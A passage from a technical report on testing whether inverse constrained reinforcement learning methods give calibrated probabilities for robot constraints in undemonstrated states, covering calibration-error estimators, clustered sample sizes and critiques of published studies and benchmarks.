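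Kumar and colleagues recommend a correction that meteorologists introduced. The squared distance in a bin is too large on average by the variance of the observed frequency, so the estimator subtracts an estimate of that variance:

$$\widehat{\text{CE}^2}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\left[(\bar q_b-\bar F_b)^2-\frac{\bar F_b(1-\bar F_b)}{n_b-1}\right].$$

In the bin of 20 cells, the squared distance and the correction both average 0.008, so they cancel. Kumar and colleagues prove that the corrected estimate needs labels in proportion to the square root of the number of bins, while the uncorrected estimate needs them in proportion to the number of bins. The corrected estimate can be slightly negative, which means that the data show no miscalibration.

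Resolution has the same problem, because chance differences between bins look like skill. In 100 simulated data sets of 250 forecasts each, Siegert found that the uncorrected estimate of resolution exceeded the true value of 0.029 by 0.0032 on average. A similar correction reduced the average error to 0.0003.

Berta and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator of calibration error exists, even in a very simple setting. They propose an estimate that is too low on average instead of too high. The tester fits a curve $\hat g$ on part of the data that predicts the frequency of forbidden states from the stated probability. On the $n$ remaining states, the estimate is

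$$\frac1n\sum_s \operatorname{sign}\big(\hat g(q_s)-q_s\big)\,(F_s-q_s).$$

Each state adds to the score if its outcome lies on the side of $q_s$ that the curve predicted, and subtracts from it if it lies on the other side. A bad curve can only lower the expected score, so a score clearly above zero is good evidence of miscalibration. In tests on classifiers with known errors, most methods that fitted and scored on the same data overestimated the error in 69–98% of cases. The held-out versions did so in 13–34%.

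They also estimate overconfidence and underconfidence separately, but for planning, the tester should separate errors that understate the risk from those that overstate it. Overconfidence includes both kinds, such as stating 0.1 when the frequency is 0.3 and stating 0.9 when it is 0.7. The first error leads a robot into forbidden cells, while the second makes it avoid cells that are already risky.

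Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, draw the diagram without choosing bins. They use isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the stated probability rises. The procedure sorts the states by stated probability and starts from their individual outcomes. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, it replaces both with their average, repeating this until the values never decrease. The flat steps that remain act as bins, so the diagram doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of bins. But because the curve is fitted to the same labels that the diagram displays, small departures from the diagonal may still be noise.

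### Counting worlds instead of cells

The corrections above assume independent labels, but cells in one world are usually dependent because they may share a wall and the same demonstrations shaped all their probabilities. The same problem arises with pupils in trials that assign whole classrooms to a treatment. According to *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, treating such data as independent makes the results look more precise than they are.

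The usual adjustment is to divide the number of observations by the *design effect*. With $W$ worlds of $m$ cells each and a correlation $\rho$ between the errors $q_s-F_s$ of two cells in the same world, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{Wm}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

For 50 worlds of 100 cells and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 20.8, so the 5,000 cells are equivalent to about 240 independent ones. If a fifth of the cells are forbidden, the standard error of the gap is about 0.026. Treating the cells as independent would give 0.006, and a harmless gap of 0.02 would look like strong evidence of a fault.

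Larger worlds don't help much. Doubling each world to 200 cells raises the effective number from 240 to 245, while doubling the number of worlds raises it to 481. Correlations in educational research mostly lie between 0 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, but cells in the same possible wall have a correlation of 1.

A *cluster bootstrap* gives a confidence interval without requiring the tester to estimate the correlation. It draws 50 worlds at random with replacement from the 50 tested, keeps all the cells of each one, and recomputes the gap. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the gaps gives an approximate 95% confidence interval. *Rank Intraclass Correlation for Clustered Data* (2023) recommends this over a version that also resamples within each cluster, since drawing the same observation twice makes the observations in that cluster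 look more alike than they are. The tester can also correct the bins for dependence by replacing the variance term in Kumar and colleagues' formula with the bootstrap variance of $\bar q_b-\bar F_b$.

The tester can also use the posterior's own samples to check calibration while accounting for both bin bias and dependence. In each world, the tester sets aside one sampled constraint, treats it as the truth, and recomputes the ECE using the probabilities from the other samples. Repeating this many times gives the range of ECEs an exact posterior would get in the same test. If the actual ECE is far above that range, the posterior is wrong. The check requires nearly independent samples, and if the posterior doesn't account for shared walls, the range will be too narrow.

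The next table gives the sample size needed to detect a gap. It assumes a forbidden frequency near 0.2, a two-sided 5% test, an 80% chance of detection, and worlds with 100 cells in the group.

| Gap to detect | Independent cells | Worlds, correlation 0.2 | Worlds, correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 32 | 7 | 32 |
| 0.10 | 126 | 27 | 126 |
| 0.05 | 503 | 105 | 503 |
| 0.02 | 3,140 | 654 | 3,140 |

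Each group needs these numbers, although one world can supply cells to several groups. The bootstrap interval is unreliable with few worlds, so 30 is a sensible minimum even for large gaps. The 100 worlds per setting suggested for the synthetic experiments are enough to detect gaps of about 0.05 if the correlation is 0.2.

Unequal weights also reduce the effective number of answers. When the tester reweights answers by their selection probabilities, the effective number is approximately the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the earlier example with 180 queried cells, half the answers had weight 10 and half had weight 1.1, so the effective number was about 110.

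### Low probabilities

Planners mostly enter cells with a low stated probability of being forbidden. Few of these cells are forbidden, so bootstrap resampling can fail. If none of the low-probability cells in the test is forbidden, none in any bootstrap sample will be either, so the frequency of forbidden cells seems to be exactly zero with no uncertainty.

A direct calculation gives a proper bound. If the true frequency is $p$, the chance that none of $n$ independent states is forbidden is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest frequency that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

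$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Supporting the claim that at most 1% of states are forbidden therefore takes a sample of about 300 independent states, none of them forbidden. For 0.1%, it takes about 3,000. If one sampled state is forbidden, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, and supporting the 1% claim takes about 475 states.

Planning for exactly 300 states is risky. If the true frequency is 0.5%, there is only a 22% chance of seeing no forbidden state among 300, so the test would usually fail to show that the frequency is below 1%. An 80% chance of doing so would take about 1,950 independent states.

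Dependence between cells matters here too, but counting worlds is again safe. If none of 300 worlds contains a forbidden low-probability cell, then at most about 1% of all worlds contain one. When each world contributes the same number of cells, the fraction of cells that are forbidden can't exceed that bound either, however correlated the cells are.

The number of posterior samples also limits how precisely a program can state a probability. If none of 100 independent samples forbids a cell, the posterior probability that the cell is forbidden could still be as high as 3%. A program needs several hundred independent samples per world before a stated probability of 1% is informative.

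### States the planner would enter

Suppose entering a state saves the robot one minute and breaking a rule costs the equivalent of 20 minutes. Entering is worthwhile if $20q_s<1$, so the planner's threshold is $t=0.05$. An error that moves a probability from 0.6 to 0.8 makes no difference to this decision, but an error that moves it from 0.10 to 0.04 does. The tester should therefore also compute the gap over $E_t$, the undemonstrated states below the threshold that the planner would enter:

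$$\text{gap}_t=\frac{1}{|E_t|}\sum_{s\in E_t}(q_s-F_s).$$

As with any test on planned states, this set includes those the robot never reached, and an exact posterior remains calibrated on it.

Approximate posteriors usually do worse on these states than on average. Suppose each of 1,000 cells has an exact probability of 0.1 of being forbidden, which is too high for the planner to enter, but the program estimates that probability from 25 independent samples. Over all the cells, the errors average out and the gap is zero. In about 271 cells, however, at most one sample forbids the cell, so the estimate is 0 or 0.04 and the planner would enter. The mean estimate for these cells is 0.029, which implies about 8 forbidden cells, but a tenth of them, about 27, are forbidden.

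Choosing the best of several options has a similar effect even without a threshold. Suppose ten routes pass independent obstacles, each with an exact risk of 0.1, and the program estimates each risk from 100 samples. The lowest of the ten estimates averages about 0.057, so the planner takes a route whose exact risk is almost twice that estimate. The error grows as the planner compares more routes. Smith and Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006, as *Valuing Winners* (2026) recounts. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives it from Jensen's inequality, which here means that the average of the lowest estimate can't exceed the lowest of the average estimates.

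The tester can check whether sampling noise causes the gap by recomputing $q_s$ for the entered states from fresh posterior samples. In the 25-sample example, the fresh estimates would average 0.1 and the gap would disappear. Drawing more samples would then solve the problem, because with 400, fewer than one cell in 1,000 would fall below the threshold by mistake. If the gap remains, the posterior itself is wrong for these states, and drawing more samples from it won't help.

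The states just above the threshold are also worth checking. If the posterior assigns 0.08 to a group of cells and only 1% of them are forbidden, the robot is taking needless detours. $\text{gap}_t$ can't detect this because it scores only states the planner enters, and if the planner enters none, there is nothing to score.

Calibration near the threshold still doesn't guarantee the best decisions. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) divides the loss from imperfect probabilities into a part due to miscalibration and a part due to giving different cases the same probability. Suppose 1,000 cells all have a stated probability of 0.04, and 40 of them are forbidden, all in one corner of the site. The planner enters every cell, and 4% are forbidden, as it calculated. A better use of the demonstrations might have identified that corner, but an adjustment based only on the stated probability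 can't, because it's the same for every cell.

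## What published constraint-inference studies have reported

A calibration test for undemonstrated states needs a stated probability that each state is forbidden, the truth about which states are forbidden, and a separate score for the states that no demonstration reached. None of the five studies described here has all three. They report other quantities, such as the share of inferred constraints that were wrong or how often a robot broke the rules. We can still learn something about undemonstrated states from those figures if we keep track of what each one measures.

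### Wrong entries in a list of constraints

Scobee and Sastry evaluated their algorithm, which outputs a list of constraints, by what they call the false positive rate. This is the share of listed constraints that the true system doesn't have, and they averaged it over ten sets of demonstrations in a nine-by-nine grid. The algorithm never lists a state that a demonstrator visited, so the false positive rate for states measures errors only on undemonstrated states. If we treat each listed state as having probability 1 of being constrained, this rate is also the calibration gap for the listed states.

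Scobee and Sastry's false-positive rate fell as they added demonstrations and rose when they lowered the threshold for accepting another constraint. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the inferred constraints reproduced the recorded routes closely, but many of them were false. A good fit to the demonstrations is therefore poor evidence about states the demonstrations never reached. In the experiment with 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle, the algorithm inferred constraints on three cells that were not part of the obstacle. A lower threshold might have caught the obstacle cells it missed, but Scobee and Sastry warn that it could also have added more false constraints.

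The studies give a figure for the states they list as forbidden, but no matching figure for unlisted states. If we treat each unlisted state as having a stated probability of 0 of being forbidden, the gap between stated probability and actual frequency is minus the share of unlisted states that are forbidden. This gap matters more for planning than the figure for listed states, because a planner will route through unlisted states.

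The definition of "false positive rate" also matters when comparing studies. It usually means the share of allowed states that a method marks as forbidden. Suppose 6 of 81 cells are forbidden, and a method lists five of them along with five allowed cells. The rate is 5/10, or 50%, by Scobee and Sastry's definition and 5/75, or about 7%, by the usual one. The usual rate divides by the number of cells that are truly allowed, so it can be low even when half the listed cells are wrong.

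McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extended the algorithm to moves with random outcomes. In their grid, an agent could move in eight directions, and each move had a 0.1 chance of going in one of the other seven. They ran the algorithm on 100 demonstrations. The first three constraints it added made the demonstrations much more likely, and the improvement dropped off after the fourth. The fifth was also correct. The sixth was wrong. Some true constraints lay outside the area the demonstrations covered, but the algorithm chose a cell on the edge of that area instead.

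The formula from the first section suggests why this error is likely at the edge, although it is exact only when the outcome of each move is certain. Suppose ten open cells along the edge would each appear in 1% of trips. The chance that 100 trips all miss a given one is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, so about four of the ten will be unvisited by chance. The lack of visits is weak evidence that each of these cells is forbidden, but it is no evidence at all for a forbidden cell far from every route. An algorithm that must add one more constraint will therefore choose an edge cell, wrongly turning weak evidence into a definite answer. A Bayesian method with a prior of 0.2 would instead give that cell a probability of about 0.41 of being forbidden, which may well be calibrated.

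When moves are partly random, a demonstrator can also enter a constrained state by accident. McPherson and colleagues treat a state as constrained if the agent may not take any action with more than a 25% chance of leading there. Aiming at a constrained cell is forbidden because the move succeeds 90% of the time. Aiming at a neighbouring cell is allowed, although each such move has a 1.4% chance of slipping into the constrained cell. If the 100 demonstrations include 200 moves made right beside the constrained cell, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them ends up inside. A tester who treats every visited cell as open would then mislabel the constrained cell. In environments like this one, "undemonstrated" should mean that no demonstrator aimed for the state.

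### Synthetic violations near the demonstrations

By October 2026, Zhang and colleagues were representing the constraint with a neural network trained partly on the synthetic violations mentioned earlier. To generate these violations, the method starts from a recorded state, randomly alters the demonstrator's controls for 24 steps and predicts the resulting trajectory with its learned dynamics model. It keeps the altered trajectory if the predicted reward, including a learned estimate of the reward the robot could still get afterwards, is higher than for the original controls.

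One paper proves that a kept trajectory must break the constraint somewhere if the demonstrator is perfectly optimal and both learned models are exact. If the trajectory didn't break the constraint, the demonstrator could have followed it and received more reward, which contradicts the assumption that the demonstrator was optimal.

But the proof guarantees only one forbidden state among the 24 steps, while the training raises the average score over all of them, so allowed states on the route can also get high scores. This is the problem of cells a and b from the first section, where the demonstrations showed that a route was closed but not where. Zhang and colleagues defend the choice by checking kept trajectories against the true constraint, and they report that a large share of the states on these trajectories were infeasible. This check has the right form because the states are selected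 by the method's output, with the true constraint used only to label them.

One study compared the learned unsafe region with the true one in four simulated mazes with obstacles of different shapes. It measured *intersection over union* (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. The new method's mean IoU was 0.707, against 0.425 for ICSDICE, the main earlier method for learning constraints from fixed data, and 0.379 for an adapted imitation method. The baselines also had 7,000 extra recorded steps, possibly including violations, that the new method didn't use.

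Points that are safe and marked safe count in neither area, so open floor doesn't inflate IoU, and IoU is more informative than plain accuracy when most of the floor is open. Each method's learned scores have a different scale, so Zhang and colleagues marked the top 15% of points as unsafe for every method. That fixes the size of the marked region in advance, so the comparison can't show whether a method predicts too many or too few forbidden states. If the true region also covers 15% of a maze, an IoU of 0.707 means that 83% of the marked points are actually unsafe, and 0.425 means 60%. We can't use either figure to interpret a particular score as a probability.

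A simpler experiment shows how large the errors can be in states the demonstrations never reached. The method was given the form of the constraint, a lower limit on a simulated robot's position, and had to infer only the value of that limit from a single demonstration. The true limit was −3.0 for both robots.

| Robot | Zhang and colleagues | ICSDICE |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | −2.98 | −1.23 |
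| BlockedAnt, a four-legged walker | −2.05 | −3.99 |

An estimate of −2.05 wrongly forbids the strip from −3 to −2.05, which restricts the robot unnecessarily. An estimate of −3.99 wrongly allows the strip from −3.99 to −3, which is the more dangerous error. Zhang and colleagues link their own error on BlockedAnt to demonstrations that fit the optimality assumption less well. This misspecified demonstrator model moved the inferred boundary by almost a whole unit. Both methods return a single number, so there is no stated uncertainty to test.

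### Safe, unsafe and undecided states

In their 2020 work on uncertain constraints, Chou and colleagues computed the probability that a state is unsafe. They assumed that the unknown obstacles are boxes and found every set of boxes that would make the demonstrations locally optimal, meaning that no small change to a demonstrated path would improve it. A state is guaranteed unsafe if all of these sets forbid it and guaranteed safe if none does. Any other state is possibly unsafe, with a probability that depends on how many of the sets forbid it, weighted by the prior.

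Unlike the maximum-entropy posterior, this belief does not change when the same demonstration is repeated, because Chou and colleagues assume that a demonstration is equally likely under every constraint that makes it locally optimal. In the three-route example, suppose no small change would improve the detour. The detour is then locally optimal whether or not x is forbidden, so the probability that x is forbidden stays at its prior of 0.2 however many workers take it. The maximum-entropy posterior gave 0.94 after three workers took it. Which number is calibrated depends on whether real demonstrators compare whole routes or settle for the first good one.

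The guaranteed-safe region can be too small to be useful. In a simulated maze, a drone that stayed inside it had a path cost of 6.29. Planning through possibly unsafe space, with contingency plans, reduced the average cost to 1.28. The cost fell because the planner used probabilities in states that the demonstrations had left undecided, so the accuracy of those probabilities matters.

Chou and colleagues checked those probabilities in the experiment described earlier, where a drone's payload weight and obstacles were uncertain. The drone followed an initial plan and switched to a contingency plan whenever it detected a violation. For each plan, they computed the share of still-possible constraints that the plan satisfied. These shares give the predicted chance of each number of violations.

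| Violations before reaching the goal | Possible constraints that the current plan satisfies | Predicted chance of this outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.10% | 0.691 |
| 1 | 54.90% | 0.170 |
| 2 | 56.33% | 0.079 |
| 3 | 73.91% | 0.045 |
| 4 | 98.00% | 0.016 |

The second row, for example, is 0.309 × 0.549, the chance that the first plan fails and the second succeeds. They then simulated 500,000 trials and found that the frequencies matched these predictions closely. The predictions imply an average of 0.53 violations with a standard deviation of 0.93, and they report 0.54 and 0.94 for the same planner.

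This test measures the calibration of path risks on paths chosen to enter regions where the constraints are uncertain. Because the true constraints were drawn from the belief itself, the test can reveal errors in the computation but not in the assumptions.

The first probability comes from uncertainty about the limit on squared control effort. The first plan flew over every possible obstacle, so its only risk was exceeding that limit. The demonstration showed that values up to 97.85 were safe but gave no evidence about where the limit lay between 97.85 and 100. A uniform prior over that range gives a 69.1% chance that the limit is above about 98.51, so the plan's squared control effort must have been roughly 98.51. Two example runs are consistent with this estimate, since the first plan failed with a limit of 98.27 and succeeded with a limit of 98.55.

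The 69.1% therefore comes from the prior. If real payloads made every limit between 97.85 and 99 equally likely, the same plan would succeed only 42% of the time, so its risk of failure would be 58% instead of the stated 31%. More demonstrations that stayed below the limit would not correct this, because they would fit every limit above their own effort equally well. To measure this gap, the tester would have to draw the limits from records of real payloads.

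Another of their experiments shows what happens when the belief gives zero probability to the true constraint. A simulated robot arm had to move past a storage rack after two demonstrations, and its belief contained only constraints with a single box. The arm swung wide of the uncertain area and hit a second object on the lower shelf. No single box could explain the demonstrations, the free space the arm had crossed and the collision, so the program added a second box and planned again, and the arm reached the goal.

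### A constraint with 70% confidence

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents CA-ICRL, a method that takes a confidence level from the user and aims to return a constraint at least as strict as the true one with that probability. For example, if the confidence level is 90% and the constraint is a minimum distance between cars, the learned minimum should be at least as large as the true one nine times out of ten.

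The paper presents this as an advance on Bayesian methods such as BICRL, which return the posterior mean of the constraint. According to the paper, the mean doesn't indicate confidence and is insensitive to the number of demonstrations. This objection is mistaken for hard constraints, where the mean over samples is the posterior probability itself and changes with the data. In the three-route example, the probability for x is 0.50 after one detour and 0.94 after three. The objection is fair for soft constraints. If the unknown is the fraction of drivers who would accept a manoeuvre, a mean of 0.5 could reflect either certainty that half would accept it or complete ignorance.

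CA-ICRL estimates the unknown fraction of people who would judge a trajectory safe. For each trajectory, a neural network outputs a Beta distribution over that fraction, a common choice for an uncertain number between 0 and 1. At 70% confidence, the method uses the distribution's 30th percentile, so the true fraction should be at least that high with probability 0.7.

The researchers tested the method on five simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and on two highway-driving tasks. The robots had to stay within a position limit, such as above −3. At 70% confidence, the share of trajectories that violated the true constraint, averaged over 50 repeats, fell below 30% for every robot except the one in the Biased Pendulum task, where every method performed poorly. In another experiment, at 80% confidence, the violation rate for a two-legged walker fell below 20% with each of 100, 200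 and 300 demonstrations. Across confidence levels from 30% to 90%, higher confidence reduced both violations and reward.

These studies treat these violation rates as agreement with the confidence level. But the confidence level is how often the learned constraint should be strict enough, while the violation rate is how often a policy's trajectories break the true constraint. Suppose the confidence level is 70%, the true limit is −3, and all 50 runs learn −3.1. If the robot mostly moves forward, perhaps only 5% of its trajectories enter the gap between −3.1 and −3. The violation rate is then far below 30%, even though none of the runs learned a strict enough constraint.

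If the policy always obeys the learned constraint, violations can happen only in runs where that constraint is too loose, so the average violation rate can't exceed the share of such runs. A violation rate of 10% therefore means the constraint was too loose in at least 10% of runs. Verifying 70% confidence requires showing that it was too loose in at most 30%, which a low violation rate can't establish.

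A high violation rate doesn't prove that the inferred constraint is poor either, because policies don't satisfy constraints perfectly. CA-ICRL's robots received random disturbances at every step, and the high rate in Biased Pendulum may come from a poor policy as much as from a poor constraint.

Zhang and colleagues ran their planner with the true constraint in four mazes and measured the share of time steps spent in violation. It was 0.018, 0.032 and 0.060 in the three mazes with rectangular obstacles, because the controller cut corners, and zero in the one with a round obstacle. Violations can therefore occur even when the constraint is correct. In the maze where the planner's rate was 0.032, an imitation method that learned no explicit constraint had a rate of only 0.001, but it reached the goal from 5 of 20 starting points, compared with 19 for the planner. Violation rate alone would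 rank the imitation method above the planner with the true constraint.

A simple, direct check of CA-ICRL's position limits would be to sample trajectories that cross the true limit after each run and see whether the learned constraint rejects all of them. The tester would then compare the share of runs that pass with 70%. If 35 of 50 runs pass, the 95% confidence interval is about 56–81%. The 50 repeats used different random seeds but the same limits, so this check would measure reliability only for a few fixed constraints, not for a population of them.

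The tester should also look for a share close to 70% instead of accepting anything above it. A method that forbids everything is useless, but it satisfies any confidence level because it is always at least as strict as the true constraint. In the single-number experiment above, ICSDICE's limit of −1.23 would count as a success, although it excludes a large allowed region. Reporting how far the learned limit lies inside the true one would show how much too strict it is.

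CA-ICRL trains its network by putting the chosen percentile of a Beta distribution into the likelihood in place of the unknown fraction, so the rest of the distribution doesn't affect the likelihood. Suppose the best-fitting value for some trajectory is 0.786. At 70% confidence, the network could output Beta(5, 1), whose 30th percentile is 0.786. At 90% confidence, it could output Beta(9.56, 1), whose 10th percentile is also 0.786. Both fit the demonstrations equally well and lead to the same constraint. A sufficiently flexible network could therefore cancel out the user's choice of confidence, which is another reason to check calibration directly.

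The choice clearly made a difference in the experiments. The network's structure may explain this, since it builds each distribution by adding up a contribution from every demonstration, which limits the shapes it can produce. But the training does not itself make the spread of the distribution match the true uncertainty. Experiments are therefore needed to check whether predictions given a 70% probability are correct about 70% of the time, especially for trajectories unlike any demonstration.

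Zhang and colleagues classify both CA-ICRL and Xu and Liu's *Uncertainty-aware constraint inference in inverse constrained reinforcement learning* (2024) as methods that use uncertainty to reduce the risk of violations. The violation rate is therefore a natural measure of success, but the stated uncertainty still needs a separate test.

### An expected calibration error for whole trajectories

An appendix to *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* reports a calibration score. The researchers simulated 500 trajectories for each robot, half feasible and half infeasible under the true constraint. They compared the network's predicted probability that each trajectory was feasible with its true label, using five equal-width bins, and computed the expected calibration error throughout training. With 150 demonstrations and 70% confidence, CA-ICRL had a lower error for four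 robots than VICRL, an earlier method that fits an approximate posterior. The two methods had similar errors on Biased Pendulum.

The comparison is useful because both methods faced the same kind of test, but it is harder to say how well calibrated either would be in use, mainly because the researchers fixed the proportion of infeasible trajectories. Suppose 10% of the trajectories a planner considers are infeasible, and an exact posterior gives some of them a 0.2 probability of being infeasible. A test set that is half infeasible oversamples infeasible trajectories by a factor of nine relative to feasible ones. This raises the odds for that group from 1:4 to 9:4, so 69% of its members in the test set are infeasible, and the exact posterior would show a gap of −0.49. A method that scored perfectly on the balanced set would greatly overstate the risk in use.

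The formula is also ambiguous. It labels each probability "feasible" if it is above 0.5 and "infeasible" if it is below, then compares the accuracy of those labels in each bin with the average "confidence". The appendix doesn't define confidence, and there are two natural readings.

If confidence means the stated probability of being feasible, even a calibrated method gets a bad score. When such a method gives trajectories a 0.1 probability of being feasible, it labels them all infeasible and is right 90% of the time. The error under the formula is 0.8, the difference between the accuracy of 0.9 and the confidence of 0.1.

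If "confidence" means confidence in the predicted label, the formula works as intended but can hide dangerous errors. Suppose 100 trajectories each have a stated probability of 0.9 of being feasible, but only 80 are. Another 100 each have a stated probability of 0.1, and none are feasible. The method has a confidence of 0.9 in all 200 labels, and 180 are correct, so the calibration error is zero. But a planner that chooses from the first group has a 20% chance of picking an infeasible trajectory, twice the stated 10%. Binning trajectories by their stated probability of being infeasible, rather than by confidence in a label, avoids both problems.

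The appendix also pools trajectories that resemble the demonstrations with those that don't. The uncertain cases lie just beyond where the demonstrators went, so the low error could come mostly from easier cases.

Someone repeating the experiment could fix most of this without new simulations. They could weight the 500 trajectories so that the share of infeasible ones matches the share among the planner's candidates, then group the trajectories by distance from the nearest demonstration and score each group separately. It would be safer to measure that distance using the robot's position and velocity than CA-ICRL's own similarity scores, which come from the method under test.

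## Why standard benchmarks can miss miscalibration

Most of the studies above report how often a policy broke the true constraint and how much reward it earned. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the field's first common benchmark, which uses the same two scores. A posterior can do well on both and still give badly wrong probabilities in states that no demonstration reached.

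### The tasks and the scores

The benchmark has five robot-control tasks in the MuJoCo simulator and two driving tasks on simulated German highways. Each task has one true constraint for the method to infer. The last column of the table gives the violation rate of VICRL, the Bayesian method that Liu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark.

| Task | Main source of reward | True constraint | VICRL's violation rate |
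|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked Half-Cheetah | Distance covered at each step | x ≥ −3 | 0% |
| Blocked Ant | Distance from the origin | x ≥ −3 | 2% |
| Biased Pendulum | Balancing a pole, with more reward on the left | x ≥ −0.015 | 39% |
| Blocked Walker | Distance covered at each step | x ≥ −3 | 7% |
| Blocked Swimmer | Distance covered at each step | x ≤ 0.5 | 59% |
| Highway, speed | Reaching the destination | Speed ≤ 40 m/s | 24% |
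| Highway, distance | Reaching the destination | Gap to other cars ≥ 20 m | 31% |

Liu and colleagues made the demonstrations by training an expert that knew the true constraint and keeping only the trajectories that never broke it. They did this for the highway tasks too, because nobody knows exactly which constraints human drivers follow. Recordings of real traffic supply only the road and the surrounding cars.

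In a standard benchmark, a method receives the demonstrations and the reward, infers a constraint and trains a policy to obey it. The benchmark scores the method on the policy's violation rate and feasible reward, which is the reward the policy collects before any violation.

For each state and action, VICRL's network outputs a Beta distribution over $\phi$, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the action is allowed. The method samples $\phi$ from this distribution and assigns a cost of $1-\phi$. Liu and colleagues say this makes the policy cautious, because it has to satisfy all the sampled constraints. But they define the cost of a whole trajectory as $1-\prod\phi$, and if the draws are independent, its expected value depends only on the means. Beta(1, 4) and Beta(10, 40) both have a mean of 0.2, so they give the same expected cost, although the first expresses much more uncertainty.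 For a hard constraint, a calibration test would check one minus the mean, which is the stated probability that the action is forbidden.

Liu and colleagues describe VICRL's $\phi$ as the probability that an action is safe, but the method's training gives reasons to doubt that number away from the demonstrations. They define "safe" as within the range of what the experts did, so an allowed action that no expert had a reason to take counts as unsafe. The training also pulls the distributions over $\phi$ towards the prior only at the states and actions in the data. In states where the data provide no information, an exact posterior stays near the prior, but VICRL's output depends on how the network extrapolates.

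Later researchers have reused the scores more often than the tasks. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) tested their method, SafeQIL, on four tasks from a different collection, Safety-Gymnasium. They recorded 40 human demonstrations per task, included VICRL among the baselines, and scored every method by reward and by a cost for unsafe behaviour.

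SafeQIL lowers the estimated value of actions in states that look unlike the demonstrations, instead of inferring a constraint. Papadopoulos and Vouros say this avoids the calibration issues of identifying constraints, and it does avoid stating a probability that a state is forbidden. But it penalises a state according to how unlikely the state is to come from the demonstrations, so it can penalise an unused but allowed corridor as heavily as a forbidden one. This error shows up in reward and cost only if the corridor would have been useful.

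### Two posteriors with the same score

Both benchmark scores depend only on the policy's trajectories and the true constraint. Two posteriors that produce the same policy therefore get the same scores, however much their probabilities differ.

Suppose a robot has to get from a dock to a shelf. A detour takes 20 steps, and the demonstrations show that it is open. A shortcut takes 10 steps but passes through cell x, which is forbidden. Side rooms contain another 80 cells, 16 of them forbidden, and any route through those rooms takes at least 30 steps. The planner minimises the number of steps plus 20 times the expected number of forbidden cells on the route.

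| Posterior | Stated probability for x | Stated probability in side rooms | Gap in side rooms | Violation rate | Steps taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated in side rooms | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0 | 0% | 20 |
| Too low in side rooms | 0.90 | 0.01 | −0.19 | 0% | 20 |
| Too high in side rooms | 0.90 | 0.90 | +0.70 | 0% | 20 |

The planner takes the detour in all three cases, so the scores are identical. We can learn little from them even about x. The shortcut is worse than the detour at any probability above 0.5, so a posterior that gave x a probability of 0.55 would score the same as one that gave it 0.99.

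The errors start to matter when the robot gets a new job that requires crossing five side-room cells. On average, one of the five is forbidden, and entering it costs 20. The robot should refuse a job worth 10 after travel, but with the low posterior the planner calculates an expected cost of only 1 and accepts. The robot should accept a job worth 40, but with the high posterior the planner calculates an expected cost of 90 and refuses.

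The general argument is short. Let $R(\pi)$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$, $d_\pi(s)$ the expected number of times it enters state $s$, and $\lambda$ the penalty for entering a forbidden state. With stated probabilities $q_s$, the planner maximises

$$J_q(\pi)=R(\pi)-\lambda\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,q_s.$$

Suppose $\pi^*$ is the best policy under $q$. Now raise the probabilities in any states that $\pi^*$ never enters, and call the result $q'$. For every other policy $\pi$,

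$$J_{q'}(\pi^*)=J_q(\pi^*)\ \ge\ J_q(\pi)\ \ge\ J_{q'}(\pi).$$

The policy $\pi^*$ never enters the altered states, so its value stays the same, and no other policy's value has risen. $\pi^*$ is therefore still the best policy, and its scores don't change.

Lowering the probabilities, by contrast, can make an avoided route attractive, but it has no effect in states that aren't worth entering even at zero risk, such as the side rooms in the example. A benchmark task can therefore expose an understated risk only where entering would be worthwhile, and an overstated risk only where it keeps the policy off a better route.

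The argument also holds for a planner that caps the expected cost, as in Liu and colleagues' benchmark. Raising probabilities away from the path of $\pi^*$ leaves $\pi^*$ under the cap and can only rule out other policies. In practice, the scores would match only approximately, since trained policies act partly at random and are rarely optimal.

Something similar happened in the benchmark's grid world, which has 49 cells and four alternative constraint maps. Liu and colleagues found that VICRL and two of the other three methods learned policies that closely matched the expert's. But the constraints these methods recovered differed greatly from the true ones, and in most settings were too restrictive.

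Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Exploratory Inverse Constraint Inference with Generative Diffusion Verifiers*, note that several constraints can explain the same behaviour equally well. A score based on a single policy can't show whether a posterior assigns the right probability to each of these constraints.

### Boundaries on the most rewarding route

Liu and colleagues chose the limits by experiment so that an agent would earn more reward by breaking each one than by obeying it. This is a sensible way to test whether a method detects a constraint. They rejected highway speed limits of 30 and 35 m/s because many cars were already going faster when a scenario began, and gaps of 40 and 60 metres because the car learned to leave the road to keep its distance.

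But as a result, the benchmark mostly tests bypassed states, where the evidence is strongest. Suppose 90% of trips by an unconstrained robot would pass −3. By the formula from the first section, five demonstrations that all stay on the allowed side multiply the odds of a constraint by $10^5$. The posterior is then above 0.999 whether the prior was 0.01 or 0.5. In uninformed states, the posteriors would stay at about 0.01 and 0.5, but that difference would barely affect the benchmark results.

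The shape of the constraint also matters. Everything beyond −3 is forbidden, so a method that forbids every position the experts never visited makes no mistakes there. Liu and colleagues motivate the robot tasks this way, writing that if no expert visited some places, "it is reasonable to infer that these locations must be unsafe". That inference holds for bypassed states but not for uninformed ones.

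### One constraint per task

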